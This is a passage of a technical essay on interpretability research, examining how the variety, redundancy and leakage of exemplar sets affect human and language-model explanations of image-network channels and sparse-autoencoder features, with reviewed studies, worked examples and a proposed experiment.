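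Generated inputs also can't show how often a facet occurs. An agent might find that a feature activates on both deadlines and cake recipes, but only a corpus can show whether recipes account for a third of its activations or one in a million.

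## Do varied examples help people predict what activates a feature?

People who understand a feature should be able to predict which new inputs activate it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines *explanation utility* as the improvement an explanation makes to such predictions:

utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

An exemplar set can serve as the explanation of a feature without a written description. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, ran the main experiments of this kind, testing people on features of image networks. They varied the number and type of exemplars and the difficulty of the test, but not how much the exemplars repeat one another. Any conclusion about redundancy therefore has to be inferred from experiments on other questions.

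### Predicting from eighteen images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels of the image classifier Inception v1. In their first experiment, one side of the screen showed nine images that activated a channel strongly, and the other side showed nine from the opposite end of the channel's activation range. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the range. The participant tried to pick the one that activated the channel strongly, and was then told whether the choice was right.

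Ten people familiar with image networks predicted what activates 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as exemplars and 82% with optimised images. Without any exemplars they were close to chance, so the photographs raised their accuracy by around 40 percentage points. They also answered more confidently with photographs than with optimised images, and 3.7 seconds faster on average.

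The optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs but were less helpful, so exemplars that produce stronger activation are not always more informative. This mildly supports selection rules that trade some activation for variety, although the optimised images also looked much less natural than the photographs.

### One exemplar or many

The second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many exemplars participants saw. Trials showed one strongly activating image, one strongly and one weakly activating image, nine strongly activating images, or nine of each.

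With photographs, accuracy was 73% for one strong exemplar and 91% for nine strong and nine weak ones. With optimised images, it was about 65% and 72%. Borowski and colleagues report that adding more images and including weak ones both tended to help, especially with photographs. The paper shows the two intermediate conditions only in a chart, without exact values, so the stated figures don't show how much each change contributed to the 18-point gain. Readers can calculate this from the released data.

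The two changes probably help in different ways. Weak exemplars let people answer by elimination. If one test photograph clearly belongs with the weak exemplars, participants can correctly choose the other without knowing what activates the channel. Several participants said they relied on this comparison. A larger or more varied set of strong exemplars would not provide the same information.

The experiment varied the number of exemplars but didn't measure how similar they were, so it can't show whether people benefited from seeing more exemplars or more kinds of exemplar.

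The comparison between one strong exemplar and nine gives a rough idea of how much complete redundancy would hurt people's predictions. If people treat nine copies as a single image, they should do about as well as with one exemplar. They might do worse if they take the copies as nine independent pieces of evidence, as the size principle predicts for people who don't notice the repetition.

Even this comparison is slightly confounded, because the single exemplars came from higher in the ranking. Each single exemplar and its test image came from the channel's top 40 photographs. Each set of nine and its test image were meant to come from the top 200, but a coding mistake reduced that pool to 110.

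The sampling also limited how repetitive the sets could be. Each of the nine exemplars came from a different part of the ranking, and identical copies rank together, so a set could contain very few of them. Different pictures of the same subject are harder to keep out because their activations vary. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, the source of the Buenos Aires planetarium pictures, so a channel that responds to domes could still have had a repetitive set.

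### Resemblance is often enough

Borowski and colleagues explain on the web page for *Exemplary Natural Images* (2021) that their task amounts to judging which test image looks more like the strong exemplars. The task is therefore easy when a feature's strongest images are near-copies. If the exemplars are nine pictures of the planetarium and one test image is a tenth, participants can match them without knowing what in the pictures activates the feature.

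The experiments included an extreme version of this situation. To check that participants were paying attention, Borowski and colleagues added some trials in which a test image was an exact copy of an exemplar. Participants missed only 2 of 180 of these trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. The results confirm that an exact copy makes the answer obvious, but they don't measure whether anyone understood a feature.

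Later work found that resemblance also predicts performance on ordinary trials. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 features from nine image networks. They gave the task to more than 1,900 crowdsourced participants and collected 76,000 answers that passed quality checks. With photographs as exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network.

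Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the participants with a program that compares images. Let E⁺ be the strong exemplars and E⁻ the weak ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a test image q to a set E. If q⁺ is the strongly activating test image and q⁻ the other, the program computes

margin = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

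The margin is large when q⁺ looks like the strong exemplars and q⁻ looks like the weak ones. A formula turns the margin into a probability of answering correctly, and the feature's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

Across the features in the 2023 data, the program's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to choose untested features from two networks, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each. A new group of 236 participants did best on the features with high scores and worst on those with low scores, as predicted.

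The program only measures how alike pictures look, using a similarity network trained to match human judgements, and has no information about what any feature is for. People may understand more about a feature than how alike its pictures look, but they can do well on this test without that understanding. As with coherence scores, a high score can also come from a narrow feature whose exemplars include no copies.

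### Would a varied set score lower?

Whether varied examples help depends on how people compare a test image with nine exemplars. They might judge its overall resemblance to the set or look for its closest match. Suppose two pictures of the planetarium have a similarity of 0.9, two mosques have a similarity of 0.8, and any other two domes have a similarity of 0.5. One exemplar set has nine pictures of the planetarium, and the other has nine different domes, including the planetarium and one mosque.

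| Exemplars | New test image | Average similarity | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine pictures of the planetarium | the planetarium | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| nine different domes | the planetarium | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| nine pictures of the planetarium | a mosque | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| nine different domes | a mosque | 0.53 | 0.80 |

People who judge overall resemblance do much better with the repetitive set when the test image is another picture of the planetarium, and only slightly worse with it when the image is a mosque. People who look for the closest match do just as well with the varied set on the planetarium and much better with it on the mosque.

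The result depends heavily on the test images. If they show only the planetarium, the repetitive set can look as good as the varied one, or better, even though it gives people little reason to think that the feature also responds to mosques.

The evidence does not settle which comparison people make. The program above uses the average. The program in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used the closest match instead, and predicted individual human choices moderately well for the early layers of one network (AUROC up to 0.71). But the two programs relied on different similarity networks, and researchers compared them with people in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly.

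Klindt and colleagues also rate each feature by the average similarity of its five strongest images. They preferred this to prediction accuracy partly because their program's accuracy was often close to perfect, so it barely distinguished one feature from another. Their rating measures coherence, so copies among the five images raise it directly.

### Harder test images

Narrow exemplars should do the most harm when the test images come from further down the activation ranking. The best evidence is the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. In the standard version of their task, the strong exemplars came from a feature's top 180 images in ImageNet's training set, and the strong test images were the next 20. For two of the nine networks, they also ran harder versions, which still took exemplars from the extremes but took test images from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the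 feature's activations.

Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the first of these steps and declined further as the test images became less extreme. With optimised images, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The paper presents this as a slight increase in difficulty, but the easy test images were all in the top 200, whereas the 99th percentile of a training set of about 1.3 million images is at roughly rank 13,000.

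Participants' accuracy on a feature in the easy version was also a poor predictor of how much their accuracy would fall in the harder versions. Participants could do very well on a feature's most extreme images and still fail to predict its response to more typical ones.

Accuracy may be lower in the harder trials because the exemplars cover too narrow a range, but the two test images are also closer together in activation, which would make the choice more difficult with any exemplars. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the harder versions with exemplars from a wider range. If accuracy recovered, the narrow exemplars would be at least partly responsible.

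The program by Klindt and colleagues, tested on a different collection of photographs, also did worse when the test images were less extreme. Fatigue and boredom can't explain a program's errors, so at least some of the difficulty comes from the images. Test images further down the ranking presumably resemble the top exemplars less.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task might be unfair because the test images could show a different facet of the feature from the exemplars. They found that the activations formed a single smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the exemplars and test images probably reflect similar behaviour. This is reasonable evidence against a facet whose activations fall in a separate range, but two facets with overlapping ranges would also produce a single peak. For example, a dome feature could respond slightly more to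 planetariums than to mosques on average without leaving a gap between them.

### Finding the part that matters

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell which part of an image activates a feature. The two test images came from the same photograph, so overall resemblance could not help people choose between them.

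The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception v1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw both copies and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. If the channel responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

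Redundant exemplars should make it much harder to predict what activates a feature, because they don't show which of their shared details matters. Nine dogs in different places would rule out the background, and nine different animals with similar heads would narrow the possibilities further.

The experiment did not make that comparison, but it did compare several types of exemplar in more than 12,000 trials. The 323 crowdsourced participants each saw only one type:

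- nine optimised images, generated with a term that rewards diversity;
- nine of the strongest photographs;
- five photographs and four optimised images;
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the part that mattered most;
- no exemplars at all.

Participants who saw exemplars were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on which of the four types they saw, and those who saw none were right 60% of the time. Each type was significantly better than no exemplars, but the differences among the types were not statistically significant. Exemplars therefore raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points, compared with around 40 in the first experiment from 2020.

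People did better than chance without exemplars because they could often guess which part of a photograph was important. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Comparing accuracy with exemplars to a chance rate of 50% would therefore greatly overstate how much the exemplars helped.

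The set that combined photographs with optimised images probably looked the most varied, but it had no clear advantage. This is weak evidence against the idea that any kind of variety helps. But mixing image types is different from showing several facets of a feature or the same trigger in many settings.

The results with blurred photographs are more informative. Varied exemplars should help people identify what activates the feature. Blurring did this for them by leaving only the most important area sharp, yet accuracy stayed about the same. Either the blurred images were hard to interpret, or people had trouble applying what they learned to a new photograph. In the second case, more varied ordinary photographs might not have helped much either.

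Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two researchers who had designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the crowdsourced participants. Accuracy varied a lot between channels and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Do diverse exemplars make a feature harder?

After their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues looked at the channels that people had found hardest. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with optimised images, while nine were right with photographs. For another it was the other way round. The images in the difficult sets seemed too diverse to the researchers. Other hard channels seemed to respond to very small details, or to features that don't match any familiar concept.

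This is only their impression, based on ten answers per channel for each type of exemplar. Still, it fits the later finding that people do better on features whose test images resemble the exemplars. If the impression is right, diversifying exemplar sets could make features harder to understand.

At least one channel is a clear exception. In the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found it easy to predict even though its exemplars varied widely. The images had different subjects but seemed to share a combination of yellow and black. Varied exemplars are evidently not a problem when people can see what the images have in common.

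Comparing different features also makes it hard to tell whether diverse exemplars make a feature harder to understand. A polysemantic feature tends to have diverse exemplars, but it will be hard to understand however they are chosen, so the diversity may not be the cause. Testing this requires showing people more and less varied sets for the same feature. The two channels above come closest, since each was hard with one set and easy with the other, but their sets also differed in whether the images were photographs.

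### What psychologists have found about variety

Psychologists have studied the effect of varied examples more directly, though in other tasks. In 1990 Osherson, Smith and colleagues described a *diversity effect* in how people generalise. People are more willing to conclude that all mammals have some biological property when told that hippos and hamsters have it than when told that hippos and rhinos have it. By the same logic, a feature that activates on both a legal notice and a homework assignment is more likely to respond to deadlines in general than one that activates on two legal notices.

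People often, but not always, treat varied examples as stronger evidence. López, Atran and colleagues reported in 1997 that Itza' Maya people in Guatemala often did not favour the more diverse examples when they reasoned about local animals, and instead drew on what they knew about the animals' ecology. Someone who already has a theory about a feature might similarly pay little attention to how varied the exemplars are.

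Variety also affects how people learn categories through practice. In a 1968 experiment, Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns, each a distorted version of one of a few originals. People who practised on more heavily distorted patterns found them harder to learn but were later better at sorting new, heavily distorted patterns. In a 2022 review, Raviv, Lupyan and Green describe similar results in many areas, including language and motor skills, with varied practice tending to slow people down at first and help them generalise later.

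The review distinguishes the number of examples from how different they are, although experiments often change both at once. Variety also doesn't help every learner. Perrachione and colleagues found in 2011 that hearing several voices helped some English speakers learn words that differed in pitch, but made learning harder for those who were worse at hearing pitch to begin with.

These findings may explain why variety could look harmful in the feature experiments. Participants saw a new feature in each trial and had only one exemplar set to learn from. In the 2021 study, they typically answered within about four to nine seconds. They were therefore at the very start of learning, when variety is most likely to hinder it. Most of the test images were also as extreme as the exemplars, so better generalisation would have been hard to detect. A researcher who spends ten minutes on one feature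 and wants to understand its whole range might benefit much more from a varied set.

### How to test repetition on its own

None of the experiments above held the number of exemplars fixed while changing how much they repeat one another. Adapting the existing task to do so would be fairly simple. For each feature, researchers could prepare three sets of strong exemplars with similar activations:

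| Set | Images shown | Distinct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| repetitive | 9 | 3, each with two near-copies |
| short | 3 | the same 3 |
| varied | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the repetitive set with the varied one would show how much redundancy hurts people's predictions when the number of images is the same. Comparing the repetitive set with the short one would show whether copies do any harm beyond taking the place of different images. If people do worse with the repetitive set than with the short one, the copies must be misleading them, perhaps because people count each copy as new evidence.

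The near-copies could be slightly different crops or other photographs of the same scene. Researchers would have to run each one through the network to check that it activates the feature about as strongly as the original does. They should also keep copies of any exemplar out of the test and show the same weak exemplars in all three conditions, so that ruling out wrong answers is equally easy in each.

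Each exemplar set needs to be tested with images from the same part of the activation range as the exemplars, and with images from the whole range, including any other known facets. People shown a repetitive set might predict activations well for the first kind of image but badly for the second. Researchers who used only the first kind could conclude that redundancy is harmless or even helpful.

Participants don't need to be specialists, because Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants should also rate their confidence, as in the earlier studies, because near-copies might make people more certain without making them more accurate. That would be a problem for anyone who decides which features to trust by how clear their exemplars look.

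The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost. They calculated that they needed about 86 features per network to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, and used 84. With 30 answers per feature, this required 63 participants, each paid $2.79. Six conditions (three sets and two kinds of test image) would require 378 participants and about $1,050 in payments, before fees and rejected answers. Using the same features in every condition should make the comparison more sensitive, but detecting a five-point difference would still take roughly four times as many features.

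The same study's public data may already contain some evidence. Each feature had ten different trials with three answers each, and a random procedure chose the nine strong exemplars for every trial. Some sets for the same feature must therefore be more alike than others, despite having similar activations. Researchers could compute a Vendi score for each set and check whether people did better or worse with the more varied ones. They would have to allow for how closely each test image resembles its exemplars. Near-copies are rare in ImageNet's training set, so this would mostly measure the effect of ordinary similarity. Testing the effect of actual copies would still require new participants.

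## How much do automated explanations depend on which examples are shown?

A language model can describe the same feature from dozens of exemplar sets, whereas a person tires after a few, so using a model makes it much easier to compare ways of choosing exemplars. Most comparisons so far have varied how strongly the exemplars activate the feature without controlling for how much they repeat one another.

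### Top exemplars and wider samples

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of filling an exemplar set, using features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They took the exemplars from the strongest activations, from a random sample of all activations, or from quantile bands in equal numbers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded the descriptions. The test for each feature had 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, spread evenly over the activation range. These are the median scores:

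| Source of the exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| random sample of activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| quantile bands | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| none (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The wider samples did slightly better on fuzzing and detection. Replacing the explainer with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered the median fuzzing score by 0.06, about twice the effect of changing the exemplars. Scores varied far more between features than between methods. With top exemplars, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83.

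Descriptions based on the top exemplars did best under embedding scoring, in which an embedding model compares the description with each passage and the score is the AUROC of the similarities. This may be because top exemplars tend to produce short descriptions with a definite subject, which resemble the passages more than a remark about prepositions and articles does. This result probably deserves less weight than the fuzzing and detection results, because human ratings of how well descriptions fit passages had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with embedding scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

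The median fuzzing score rose slightly with more exemplars, from 0.73 with 10 to 0.74 with 20 and 0.76 with 40, then slipped to 0.75 with 60. The pipeline normally shows 40 exemplars sampled across the activation range, so ten exemplars from the whole range seem to have worked about as well as 40 from the top. This could be because top exemplars repeat one another, or because strong activations, however varied, reveal little about weak ones.

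### Why sharp descriptions fail on weaker activations

Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of two rates:

accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

Descriptions written from top exemplars were the best at excluding non-activating passages. But they were worse at covering activating ones, and lost accuracy faster than the other descriptions as activations weakened.

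A description can miss many of the passages that activate a feature and still have a fairly high detection accuracy. The description of the buffer feature based on its top exemplars had an accuracy of 0.74. If the scorer rejected all 100 non-activating passages, it accepted only 48 of the 100 activating ones. On the same assumption, it accepted 86 with the looser description, which had an accuracy of 0.93.

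The choice of test passages can also reverse a comparison. Take two imperfect descriptions of the deadline feature, with invented rates:

| | "legal deadlines" | "dates and time limits" |
|---|---|---|
| accepts, in the strongest tenth | 95% | 85% |
| accepts, over the whole range | 50% | 70% |
| rejects, among non-activating passages | 98% | 88% |
| accuracy, strongest tenth | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| accuracy, whole range | 74% | 79% |

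The narrow description wins by ten points on the strongest activations and loses by five on the whole range.

Whether an explanation should cover a feature's weaker activations depends on what they are. Cunningham and colleagues show a feature whose strong activations fall mostly on apostrophes, while the weaker ones include other punctuation. The description "apostrophes" omits this related punctuation, which a wider sample could reveal. But Parkhamchuk and Payne, who examined features of Gemma 2 2B, found that activations below the top of the range, which made up more than 98% of the total, often looked much noisier. If they are mostly noise, a description that ignores them loses accuracy but misses little of substance, and one that covers them may be as vague as the second description of the leftovers feature.

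### Testing the same descriptions on random text

Cunningham and colleagues kept the same exemplars but changed the fragments used to test the explanations. Their usual test mixes five strongly activating fragments with five random ones. When they used only random fragments, simulation scores were significantly lower. SAE features still scored higher than neurons and the other directions they tried, especially in the early layers.

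Part of the drop may come from narrow descriptions, since GPT-4 had seen only five of the top 20 fragments. But a high correlation is also easier to get when a test contains extremes. Suppose three strong passages have activations of 8, 9 and 10, and three random ones have 0, 1 and 2. A scorer that can tell only which group a passage belongs to might predict 9 for every strong passage and 1 for every random one. Its predictions would correlate with the true values at 0.98. If the same description were tested on only the three random passages, the scorer would predict 1 each time and there would be no correlation.

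Ten random fragments of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, too little text for most features to activate strongly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the random-only scores to be too low, though they accept that random text would be the better test if there were enough of it.

GPT-4 receives the activation of every token in the top fragments, so its explanations can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. For example, it described one feature as the number 5, with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. Varied fragments give an explainer more of these incidental clues than copies of the same fragment do.

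### What happens when the sample changes

If a description depends little on which strong exemplars the explainer happens to see, a fresh sample should lead to about the same description and the same score. van der Ben and colleagues tested this in a study that varied four choices:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub);
- the *draw*, meaning the particular sample of strongly activating passages (five draws);
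- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

The experiments used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with a target of about 250 features in each condition. The draw experiment had 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Three of the four scores were simulation, detection and fuzzing.

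The fourth was purity, the score from the CircuitLens comparison that Puri, Jain and colleagues introduced in *FADE* (2025). A language model rates natural passages as fitting the description, partly fitting it or not fitting it. A program discards the middle group, ranks the rest by how strongly they activate the feature, and computes the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the top j passages that fit the description, and rⱼ is the share of all fitting passages among those j. The formula averages pⱼ over the ranks of the fitting passages. If the fitting passages rank first, third and fourth, purity is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.81. Purity is 1 only if every fitting passage activates the feature more strongly than every other passage.

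Copies in an exemplar set can make a narrow description look pure. Suppose someone describes the deadline feature as "class-action deadlines" and tests it on the ten legal notices from earlier sections. The seven settlement notices fit the description and rank above the other three, so purity is 1. In a more varied sample of ten, the only class-action notices might rank third and eighth, for a purity of (1/3 + 2/8) / 2 ≈ 0.29.

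Each draw took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly. Gemini Flash then wrote a new description, and the researchers computed new scores. The main text of the paper attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the draw, along with 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. The appendix has somewhat different figures. They are percentages, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

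| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The rows add up to about 100% without including differences between features. A figure of 50% therefore means half of the variance from these five sources, not half of the difference in scores between features.

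To see whether features keep their scores from draw to draw, van der Ben and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation*:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and estimates can fall slightly below 0 when the scores aren't consistent at all. Across draws, the ICC for simulation was −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus, and for purity it was −0.01 and −0.08. It was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Simulation scores were much more stable when the descriptions were reworded but the test passages stayed the same, with an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus.

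Researchers who use simulation scores to pick features for closer study may pick different features depending on which examples are drawn. The ten features with the highest scores in one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten from another draw about as much as two random lists would.

### Did the descriptions change, or only the scores?

Descriptions do not always change much with the exemplars. For at least one Pythia feature, all five draws of exemplars led to nearly the same description, which was about algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions. The simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the scoring passages, not the descriptions.

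In other cases the description changed with the examples. For one feature, one draw led to "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" (simulation score −0.32), and another led to technical questions or discussions, often from forums (0.71). These may be two facets of the feature, or two guesses at a broader pattern such as technical writing.

Across all Pythia features, descriptions from different draws of exemplars had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.85 for descriptions by different explainers. New exemplars therefore seem to change a description more than rewording does, but less than a new explainer does. It is hard to tell how big a change 0.89 represents without a figure for descriptions of unrelated features.

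The tests were also very small. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation between features in the same draw. At an accuracy of 0.75, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.10 on 20 passages, compared with 0.03 on the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used. Much of the instability might disappear with longer tests.

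On Pythia, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each feature had its own independent sample, chance differences would nearly cancel out over 239 features, and the means would differ by a few hundredths. The five draws also rank in the same order on Apertus, a different model with different features, so something must have moved the scores of all the features in a draw together.

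One possible cause is a shared random seed, which would pick the same ranks in the same order for every feature. If the scorer tends to give higher numbers to passages near the start of a list, all the scores would then rise or fall together. This explanation is a guess, but based on the published means and standard deviations, differences between the five means account for roughly 40% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores. We therefore can't treat the 50% or 59% as the effect of what the exemplars contained.

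The search pool may also have been too small, at 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. In the corpus experiment, which selected features in the same way, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating passages in the Pile sample. For many features, then, the 100 strongest passages probably either included some where the feature was inactive or numbered fewer than 100.

These results don't isolate the effect of redundancy, because a new draw changed the exemplars' content, their strength and apparently the test passages at once, and the study did not measure how similar the exemplars were. Repetition could even make results look more stable. If 70 of a feature's 100 strongest passages were copies of one notice, each draw of ten would contain seven copies on average, and all five draws would probably lead to the same narrow description. A researcher could easily take that agreement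 as evidence that the description is right.

Changing the corpus is a better way to find missing facets, since it brings in different kinds of text. For one Pythia feature, the explainer described bacterial infections when shown examples from the Pile, diseases when shown Wikipedia, and computer viruses when shown GitHub code. "Infection, biological or digital" might cover all three, but the explainer didn't give that description from any single corpus. Differences between corpora are not always this informative. Scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text, so a change of subject can't fully explain the instability.

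### Narrow, broad and misdirected descriptions

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a description. Parkhamchuk and Payne therefore read the descriptions themselves. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe each one through Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. They then judged the descriptions by criteria such as coverage, clear limits and brevity. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

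- seven had poor *sensitivity*, which here means that the description was too narrow or too broad;
- seven described the inputs of a feature that is easier to understand by its effect on the model's output;
- three were unclear or too long;
- two were factually wrong.

Better exemplars would most obviously help with the first group. They would do little for the second, where the explainer needs to see which words the feature makes more likely. One of the two wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in the letter u. The examples for that feature may have been adequate, and the explainer failed to notice the letter.

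Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the sensitivity failures to using the strongest examples without near misses or weaker activations. They built an agent that could view exemplars from the whole range of activations, write its own test passages and revise its description. It did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For instance, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

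However, the average scores did not improve. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% across fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, while Delphi averaged 83.8%. Interpretability experts who investigated the same features by hand averaged 67.6%.

Delphi described one feature as the phrase "so far", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If half the test passages were activating, Delphi's score means that the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating ones. Either "so far" accounts for nearly all of the feature's activations, or the scorer accepted the other phrases too. But the human description also covers "so far", so a scorer that applied it properly should have done about as well.

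Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that scorers have trouble applying descriptions with many qualifications. They consider the human descriptions better, though by their own criteria. If they are right about scorers, comparisons between exemplar sets could be biased against varied sets. A varied set could lead an explainer to write a more complete description with more conditions, which would then score lower because it is harder to apply.

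Using several scores makes it easier to tell mistakes in descriptions apart. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Its purity is high because the natural passages that activate it strongly contain the word. Its clarity is low because most new sentences about belts don't activate it. Both scores are low for a feature described as "each" that also responds to many unrelated words, since the description leaves out much of what activates it.

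Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons that Choi and colleagues at Transluce produced in 2024. Many had good simulation scores but low purity. Keeping only the top 10% by simulation score barely improved clarity and made purity worse. Puri and colleagues note that the explainer had been trained on descriptions selected for their simulation scores. Choosing among descriptions by a single score can therefore favour ones that cover only part of a feature.

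*SAEExplainer* gives examples of the opposite mistake. An early version of its explainer described one feature as naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from that description activated the feature. The final version described it as shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including ships' cancellation and fate, and all of the texts written from that description activated it. For another feature, the description "HTML tags and their attributes" failed completely, while a description of the tags for superscript text succeeded.

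Much of this problem comes from the explainer itself. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 21% of the texts written from Neuronpedia's standard descriptions activated the intended feature. The figure was 39% when GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for Neuronpedia, and 46% for SAEExplainer, which learned from the activations its earlier descriptions produced. None of these comparisons was designed to vary the exemplars. As in PRISM's test, a description that is too narrow can still get a perfect score.

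### When test passages repeat the exemplars

As the deadline example showed, copies among the test passages can make a narrow description look accurate. This is a form of *leakage*, in which the test contains passages the explainer has already seen, or copies of them.

The most direct form of leakage is testing a description on the same passages used to write it. Van der Ben and colleagues may have done this in their detection test. Their appendix lists the ten strongest passages as both the source of the description and the activating half of the test, although it refers elsewhere to held-out passages.

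Using separate passages for the exemplars and the test is not enough if some passages are copies of each other. If Cunningham and colleagues picked their five exemplars and five strongly activating test fragments at random from the top 20, a single pair of copies in the top 20 would have a 13% chance of being split between the exemplars and the test fragments. If the top 20 included seven copies of one text, that text would have an 84% chance of appearing in both sets.

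The effect on the score is easy to work out. Let c be the share of activating test passages that are copies of exemplars, and let q be the share of the remaining activating passages that the scorer accepts. If it accepts every copy, the share it accepts overall is

c + (1 − c) × q

which is too high by c × (1 − q). The error is largest for descriptions with a low q, meaning the narrow ones. A description that covers everything gains nothing from leakage.

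Leakage can reverse a comparison between descriptions. In the earlier example, "legal deadlines" had an accuracy of 74% over the whole activation range, and "dates and time limits" had 79%. If 60% of the activating test passages are copies of exemplars, and the scorer accepts all the copies under both descriptions, it accepts 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of activating passages under the narrow description and 88% under the broad one. With unchanged rejection rates, the narrow description's accuracy rises to 89% and the broad one's to 88%. A study with this much leakage could conclude that varied exemplars don't help, even if they do.

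Splitting by document is the simplest protection. All passages from one contract go either to the explainer or to the test, so overlapping windows cannot end up in both. This does not help when two websites carry the same notice, so the earlier rule of keeping near-duplicates together is still needed. A program can apply both rules by grouping documents that contain near-duplicates of each other and then splitting by group. It should average the test results within each group before averaging over groups, so that a notice with seven copies counts once.

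Merging passages into groups requires a strict similarity threshold. With a loose one, a chain of small similarities can join hundreds of passages into a single group. All the legal notices might fall into one group, so the explainer could see only legal texts while the test contained only homework and competitions. A low score would then show that the description fails on a facet the explainer hadn't seen. That is worth testing, but separately and with its own score.

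For rare features, splitting the examples so that the explainer and the test share no documents may leave very little to test on. If a feature's 40 activating passages come from three documents and the explainer sees two of them, only one document is left for the test. An accuracy of 95% on passages from that document would be much weaker evidence for the explanation than 95% on passages from 20 unrelated documents, so the score should be reported with the number of unrelated documents tested.
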